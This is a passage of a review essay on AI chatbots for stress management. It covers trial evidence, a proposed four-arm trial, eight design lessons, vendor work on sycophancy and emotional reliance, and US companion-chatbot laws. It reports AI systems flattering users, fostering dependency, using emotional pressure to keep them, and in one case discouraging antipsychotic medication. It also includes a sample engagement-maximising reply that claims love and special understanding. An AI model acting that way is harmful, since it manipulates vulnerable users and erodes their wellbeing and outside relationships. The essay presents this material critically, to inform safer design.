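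### What the reviews add

Reviews can't make up for weak comparisons in the trials they cover. In *The Emerging Roles of AI in Self-Directed Stress Management*, Reyes, Teo and Hartanto (2026) found 35 studies of people using AI to manage stress without a clinician, of which only 11 were randomised trials. They group the tools by what they do, such as teaching coping skills, offering company or detecting stress, and call the evidence promising but preliminary.

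Reyes and colleagues classified results as improvement, little change or worsening, and didn't pool effect sizes. This is a sensible way to summarise interviews and trials together, but it counts an improvement in a study without a control group the same as one in a careful trial. The number of improvements is therefore weak evidence of how well AI works. The review also left out preprints, so it may have missed some of the newest studies along with some of the weakest.

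Vannoy and colleagues didn't pool effects either, so the most useful pooled comparison is still the one by Gordon and colleagues, in which digital programs did much better against inactive controls than against active ones. Chatbots may not follow this pattern, but it would be unwise to assume that they don't. The pooled depression effect of 0.61 for chatbots, mentioned earlier, is hard to interpret without knowing how much of it came from trials with waitlist controls.

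A review now under way should help. Druart and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Placebos and Controls Used in Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Intervention Trials*, set out a plan to examine studies of language-model health chatbots published since January 2023. For each study, two reviewers will record the type of control, the reason for choosing it and who knew which group people were in. They will also judge whether the control deals with two things that people often confuse:

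- **Placebo response:** any change in people who get a sham treatment, including recovery that would have happened anyway.
- **Placebo effect:** the part of that change that comes from expecting to get better, or from learned associations with treatment.

Druart and colleagues argue that a good control for a chatbot may need to match its appearance, notifications and level of interaction, as well as the time it takes. They expect many trials to fall short. They had not begun full screening when they submitted the plan, so there are no results yet.

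The plan also includes a check of whether trials with weaker controls report more successes. This will be informative, but it won't settle how much the control matters, because trials with waitlists may differ from the others in many other ways. The plan is to count positive and null findings rather than measure effects, and to exclude work that hasn't been peer reviewed.

### The same scrutiny for studies of harm

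Flourish reduced loneliness by about 0.17 standard deviations relative to the waitlist (p = 0.040), and giving up AI reduced it by 0.10 (p = 0.028). Both effects are small, so a reader who finds the evidence of benefit from Flourish fragile should find the evidence of harm from AI use fragile too.

Zhao and colleagues made two predictions, one about loneliness and one about emotional state, but didn't correct the p-values for testing both. A simple correction would double the p-value for loneliness to 0.056. They also departed from their registered analysis by using every survey rather than only the first and last, though this made little difference.

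Their participants had all said they would give up AI for $40 a week, which rules out people who depend on it or value it more than that. Among those who completed the final survey, 19% of the fourteen-day group had used AI when they weren't supposed to, compared with 8% of the one-day group. These lapses probably made the effect look smaller, but the unequal dropout and pay could have biased it either way, so the true effect isn't necessarily larger than 0.10.

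Links between heavy use and loneliness are even weaker evidence. Heavy users in the ChatGPT trial ended up lonelier. But after accounting for time spent using the chatbot, Fang and colleagues found that participants as a whole became slightly less lonely and also socialised slightly less. They note that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

In Zhang and colleagues' survey of Character.AI users, 108 of the 439 people who returned after a year had stopped using chatbots, and the researchers counted their use as zero. The results were similar without those 108 people. But people may stop because their social life has improved, which would link chatbot use to isolation even if chatbots did no harm.

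The trial by Kirk and colleagues is stronger than most, with random assignment, a sample that resembled the UK population and little dropout. They also corrected most of their p-values for multiple tests. People who discussed personal topics had slightly worse emotional health, and this difference remained statistically significant after the correction (p = 0.033). In this respect, the finding is better supported than any single benefit of Flourish. But the difference was tiny, and the trial had no group without AI.

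*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) used a better comparison. One group chatted with the companion app Replika every day for 21 days while the other played word games, and the researchers contacted participants again four weeks later. Both groups had a daily task and reminders, so the routine couldn't easily explain a difference between them. A difference could still come from talking about oneself rather than from talking to an AI.

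How reassuring a result is also depends on the size of the trial. Simonsson and colleagues had enough participants for an 80% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 1.55 or more for distress. In the internet group, 4% were distressed, so meditation would have had to distress about 6% for the trial to reliably detect the increase. A smaller increase could still affect thousands of people if an app had a million users.

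### A trial that could separate the explanations

Researchers could test what AI guidance contributes by randomly assigning people to four groups for eight weeks. All four groups would use the same app, with the same session length and reminders.

| Group | What people do | What comparing it with the AI guide shows |
|---|---|---|
| AI guide | Follow meditations that the AI writes for them | (the program under test) |
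| Recording | Hear meditations that the AI wrote for someone else with a similar goal | Whether the personal fit matters |
| Human guide | Follow a teacher who speaks to them through the app | Whether AI guides as well as a person |
| Attention | Chat with the same AI about neutral topics, such as films | Whether the benefit needs meditation at all |

The recordings would have to omit names and private details. They would use the same voice as the AI guide and offer as much variety, which would remove the main weakness of the MindfulAgents comparison. To test whether AI beats the best existing products, researchers could add a fifth group that uses a library of expert recordings. The planned Singapore trial has versions of three of these groups, but not the human teacher, for a 15-minute exercise.

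The human group would need many teachers, perhaps twenty or more, so that the result didn't depend on one person's talent. The researchers should also decide beforehand how much worse the AI could be and still count as an acceptable substitute, then check whether the confidence interval rules out anything worse. They need this test because failing to find a difference, as in the comparison of ChatMind and ChatGPT, doesn't show that two guides are equally good.

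Participants would know whether they had been assigned a human or an AI, and researchers couldn't hide this without deceiving them. But researchers can ask everyone after the first session how much they expect to benefit. If the AI group expected more and improved more, expectation would be a serious alternative explanation for the greater improvement.

The main outcome should be a single wellbeing score collected from every participant three months after the program ends, including those who quit early. The researchers could make the three comparisons in a fixed order (attention, recording, human) and stop at the first that is not statistically significant. This keeps the overall chance of a false positive at 5% without further correction.

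Detecting an effect of 0.15 requires about 700 people per group in each comparison. Adjusting for starting scores with a correlation of 0.6 reduces this to about 450, and allowing for 25% dropout raises it to about 600, or 2,400 people in all. That's large for this field, but Kirk and colleagues studied 2,028 people for a month.

Someone outside the teaching team should ask participants about unpleasant effects every week, in private and with a specific checklist. The researchers should also record how much time participants spend with others and whom they ask for help, to detect any loss of contact even if wellbeing improves.

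An independent team should run the trial and analyse the data, even if a company supplies the app. The team should keep the model and its instructions unchanged throughout and archive both. When a newer model replaces the old one, a smaller trial could randomly assign people to either model and check whether the results still hold.

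## Design lessons for emotionally supportive assistants

Developers have to decide now how their assistants should behave, and a trial of 2,400 people would take years. The existing evidence supports eight lessons, some much more strongly than others.

### Eight lessons

1. Make the assistant polite and attentive, but don't have it claim feelings or a friendship with the user. This lesson has the strongest support, because Kirk and colleagues randomised warmth itself in their large UK trial, and it increased attachment without improving wellbeing. Attachment peaked at a moderately warm setting, so "moderate" may not be a safe compromise, and a cautious developer would aim lower. The cost is that people find a cooler assistant less engaging and feel less understood by it.

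2. Keep sessions short and give them a clear end. The evidence here is weak, because the link between heavy use and worse outcomes in the trial by MIT and OpenAI is only a correlation. Short sessions probably don't sacrifice much, since about ten minutes of meditation a day reduced anxiety a little in the trial by Glick and colleagues. They may frustrate someone who has only just begun to open up.

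3. Suggest things to do with other people, such as texting a classmate or planning a walk with a neighbour. Daily personal conversations with an AI made people lonelier in the large French experiment, while students who used Flourish became slightly less lonely. This evidence is only indirect, because neither study tested such suggestions on their own. The cost falls on people who have nobody to text.

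4. Have experts limit what the model can write, and have them check what users actually hear. MindfulAgents' developers turned to expert-approved templates after their first version made up guidance. There is reasonable evidence that their changes made scripts more accurate, but none that they made users safer. Expert time is expensive, and tight limits leave less room for personal detail. The American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) recommends that people regularly check a representative sample of conversations, which would catch errors that appear after the experts have approved a template.

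5. Ask about bad experiences with specific questions, and stop the practice if it is making someone worse. Britton and colleagues showed that a general question misses most of the problems, so the case for asking specifically is good. Whether a chatbot's questions would prevent any harm is unknown. They also take time, and might lead some users to look for problems.

6. Help people who want a human listener to reach one. In the experiments by Shi and colleagues, the AI's lead on empathy disappeared among people who had wanted a human, but its lead on satisfaction didn't. The case for this lesson therefore depends as much on respecting people's choices as on better results. Human listeners also cost money and may not be free when someone needs them.

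7. Disagree with users when agreement would harm them. Ibrahim and colleagues found that people who used a flattering AI were a little less satisfied with their social lives than people who used a neutral one. That result was small and exploratory. The case of the man whom ChatGPT discouraged from taking his antipsychotic is a stronger reason, even though it's a single case. Disagreement has a real cost, because many people choose an AI in the hope that it won't judge them.

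8. Judge the assistant by users' wellbeing weeks later as well as by their ratings after a chat. The evidence for this is good. In both Li's experiment and the French one, conversations that felt good at the time brought no lasting relief from loneliness. Follow-up surveys are slow, though, and a developer may have replaced the model before the answers come in.

### A third meditation at 1.40 a.m.

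Suppose a woman has a presentation at nine in the morning. She has done two ten-minute meditations with an assistant since one o'clock, still feels tense and asks for another. Earlier in the evening she mentioned that her sister is good at calming her down. An assistant built to maximise engagement might reply:

> I love that you came back, and I'm so proud of you. I've made you a special 15-minute session about tomorrow's presentation, and there's another if you're still awake afterwards. That's a three-session streak! I'm here all night, and nobody knows how hard this week has been like I do. What scares you most about tomorrow?

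An assistant that followed the lessons might reply:

> Two sessions haven't settled you, so a third may not help much. Did either of them make you feel worse, such as panicky, or as if things weren't real? If so, I'd suggest leaving meditation for tonight. It may help to sit up, put a light on and feel your feet on the floor. If neither did, you could listen to the sounds in the room for three minutes, then put your phone out of reach, even if you're still awake. You could text your sister at breakfast. If you'd like to talk to a person now, or you don't feel safe, you can call or text 988.

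(988 is the US crisis line.)

In the first reply, the assistant claims to feel love and pride and to have a special understanding of the user. It also agrees to her request at once, although two sessions have already failed to help. In the second reply, the assistant acknowledges that she is still tense, questions her request, and doesn't mention any feelings of its own.

Each reply includes a question, but for a different reason. "What scares you most about tomorrow?" will probably get a long answer and may set her worrying again. Her answer to the question about feeling panicky or unreal determines what she should do next, and the assistant has to ask because detachment is easy to miss. Clinicians could write the instructions about the light, the floor and the sounds in advance, so the model would only have to choose between them.

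The streak and the extra session give her reasons to stay awake. The second reply ends by suggesting that she put her phone on the other side of the room. It also suggests talking to her sister at breakfast, because few people want to ring a relative at 1.40 a.m., and offers a human listener she can talk to before then.

If a user answers that she feels fine and would like a third meditation, the assistant should give her a short one. She's an adult, and there's little reason to think another ten minutes would hurt her. If she asks for three every night, she may be using them for reassurance, and the assistant could bring this up during the day, when she is less tired.

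The first reply might well get the higher rating that night, and it would produce more minutes of use. To find out which style helps, a developer would have to assign users to the two styles at random and ask them a month later how anxious they are and how well they are sleeping.

### Where the lessons conflict

Warmth may keep people practising. The friendly personality of Mindy, the chatbot that Kumar and colleagues tested, may be one reason its users started more exercises. A meditation that people abandon after a week won't help them, so some extra attachment could be acceptable if it leads to regular practice. But the warm models' lead in engagement shrank over the month in the UK trial, so warmth may increase long-term use less than it first appears to. Variety and useful content can also keep people interested, without requiring the AI to act like a friend. A developer who adds warmth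 should check that the extra sessions improve wellbeing, and remove the warmth if they don't.

Advice to call a friend is of little use to someone who has no friends, and it may even hurt. The American Psychological Association's advisory warns that people in poor or rural areas may be at higher risk of dependency, because a chatbot can become their main source of support. The people with the most to gain from an assistant may therefore also be the most exposed to its risks. It would be better for the service to find them another person to talk to, as Li did for the students, than to make the assistant colder or cut their sessions short, which would still leave them with no one else. An app could arrange a regular call from a trained volunteer or a place in a local group, though this costs far more than displaying advice to seek social contact.

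Limits on use can be paternalistic. An adult who talks to a chatbot for two hours on a bad night may have made a sensible choice, and a lockout could cut her off when she most needs company. A reminder leaves the decision to her. People could also set their own limits during the day and have the assistant mention them at night. Hard limits are easier to defend for children, and US lawmakers have applied them there.

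### What OpenAI and Anthropic have done

In October 2025, OpenAI announced that it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models (*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*). It is concerned about attachment that comes at the expense of a person's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed possible signs of heightened attachment. That would be about 1.2 million people, based on the user count behind its estimate for psychosis and mania.

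OpenAI retrained ChatGPT with help from more than 170 clinicians. On difficult test conversations about emotional reliance, 97% of the new model's replies passed automated grading, compared with 50% for the previous GPT-5. Clinicians found 42% fewer undesirable replies from the new model than from GPT-4o. But across sensitive replies in general, the clinicians agreed with each other about what makes a good reply only 71% to 77% of the time.

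One of OpenAI's sample replies is to a user who prefers talking to AI over people. It includes the line "I'm here to add to the good things people give you" and encourages contact with others, in keeping with the third lesson. It also describes the assistant as "really glad" and ends by asking why conversations with it feel easier. The user's answer might reveal a fear of being judged, which would be useful to know, but the question also keeps the conversation going.

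Anthropic has concentrated more on sycophancy. In tests it published in December 2025, one AI model played a user over dozens of exchanges and another graded Claude's replies. Claude Opus 4.5 scored at least 70% lower than Opus 4.1 on both sycophancy and encouraging delusions. Anthropic also had its models continue real conversations in which an older Claude might have been too agreeable. Opus 4.5 changed course in only 10% of these, compared with 37% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. Not all the conversations needed correcting, so the other 90% weren't all failures for Opus.

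Anthropic thinks the gap reflects a trade-off between warmth and pushback. It had trained Haiku to push back more, and testers sometimes found this excessive. The test is also relevant to the woman awake at 1.40 a.m., since an assistant that has already agreed to two meditations may be less likely to question the third. Later training reduced the problem at least in relationship advice, where Anthropic reports that Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6.

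All these figures measure what the models wrote, not whether users became less dependent or felt better. OpenAI also added break reminders for long sessions, but its announcement gives no results for them.

### Professional guidance

The American Psychological Association's advisory matches most of the eight lessons. The association asks developers to make chatbots less human-like and less flattering, to encourage breaks, and never to steer people away from real-life conversations. It warns that chatbots may reinforce the cycle of reassurance-seeking in people with anxiety or obsessive-compulsive disorder. It also calls for trials that use more than waitlist controls and follow people for longer. It is stricter than the lessons on one point, advising people not to use chatbots or wellness apps in place of a qualified professional.

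The advisory's recommendation to limit the AI's memory has weaker support. It is based on the idea that memory creates the illusion of a continuous relationship, but in the UK trial memory hardly changed how people saw the AI. An assistant with no memory of earlier sessions also can't detect that this is someone's third meditation of the night, or ask the next day whether the practice left them feeling unreal. A reasonable compromise would be for the assistant to remember only safety information.

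The American Psychological Association followed up in 2026 with a guide for users. According to the association's *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals*, the guide suggests that users ask the AI to challenge their thinking and not let AI use interfere with their sleep or social life. This relies on users to protect themselves, which they may be least able to do when they're upset.

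The same release describes a survey of 1,242 psychologists. Among those whose patients had ongoing conversations with chatbots, 41% said patients used the chatbots to reinforce healthy coping skills, and 36% said patients were developing some dependency. These percentages are shares of psychologists, not patients. Only about 6% of the psychologists invited took part.

### Laws in force and laws to come

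Twelve US states had passed laws on companion chatbots by September 2026, according to Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*. All twelve require chatbots to disclose that they are AI and to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. Three were already in effect:

- **New York:** New York State's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) requires a notice that the user isn't talking to a human, at the start of a conversation (at most once a day) and at least every three hours after that.
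- **California:** California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025) requires a reminder to take a break every three hours, but only for users the company knows are minors.
- **Hawaii:** Hawaii Legislature's *Relating to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) forbids companions to discourage known minors from leaving a conversation. Companies must also show minors either a permanent AI label or hourly reminders that include a suggestion to take a break.

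Reminders every three hours are too infrequent to matter for most wellbeing programs, since someone could do eighteen ten-minute meditations in a row before seeing one. Hawaii's ban on discouraging people from leaving fits the evidence better, because De Freitas described companion platforms that used emotional pressure when people tried to leave.

At least eight states also have laws specifically about chatbots that provide mental health care or claim they can. Nevada, Utah and Illinois passed the first three. Tennessee has barred AI systems from presenting themselves as licensed mental health professionals since July 2026, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). Laws like this target deception about qualifications rather than attachment.

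Much stricter rules for minors will follow in 2027. California's Adam's Law will require companies either to determine users' ages or to give everyone the protections meant for children (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). Eichen and Leong add that the law's definition of a companion chatbot probably covers some general-purpose assistants. From July, *SB 1119* (GovBuddy, 2026) sets default limits of one hour per session and two hours per day, with memory and push notifications switched off. Only a parent can change these settings. Companies must also take reasonable steps to stop the chatbot from flattering children excessively or encouraging them to rely on it for emotional support. The older break reminders for minors appear to lapse in January, six months before the new limits begin.

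New York's governor signed a law in October 2026 that takes effect on 1 January (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). *S. 9051--B* (New York State Senate, 2026) bars chatbots from flattering minors, suggesting that the chatbot has human emotions, or asking unprompted questions about a minor's feelings. It also bars them from using what a minor told them about their own health or personal life in an earlier session.

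These last two rules conflict with the fifth lesson. If a 16-year-old became frightened during a meditation, the assistant apparently couldn't bring it up the next morning. Adam's Law partly avoids this problem because its memory restriction exempts information needed to keep the child safe.

### Tests on users

Some of the measures that companies, psychologists and lawmakers favour have been through randomised trials, with mixed results.

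| Measure | Who recommends or requires it | What trials on users found |
|---|---|---|
| Less human-like warmth | American Psychological Association; California and New York for minors from 2027 | Less attachment, no change in wellbeing over a month (Kirk and colleagues) |
| Less flattery | American Psychological Association, Anthropic; California and New York for minors from 2027 | Slightly more satisfaction with social life (Ibrahim and colleagues) |
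| Less memory | American Psychological Association; California and New York for minors from 2027 | Little effect on how people saw the AI (Kirk and colleagues) |
| Telling users it's an AI | All twelve state laws | Usually slightly lower ratings for empathy |
| Encouraging contact with people | OpenAI | Slightly less loneliness, but as part of a whole app (Cachia and colleagues) |
| Referral to crisis services | All twelve state laws, OpenAI, Anthropic | No serious events in a two-week trial of Woebot that excluded people at high risk (Campellone and colleagues) |

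Telling people that they are talking to an AI doesn't prevent attachment. Participants in the UK trial knew they were talking to one, and many were still sad when the conversations ended. These trials recruited adults or college students. Under-18s, whom the strictest laws protect, may react differently.

Break reminders would be easy to test. A company with millions of users could show them to a random half for a month, then ask both halves how they were sleeping and how often they had seen their friends.
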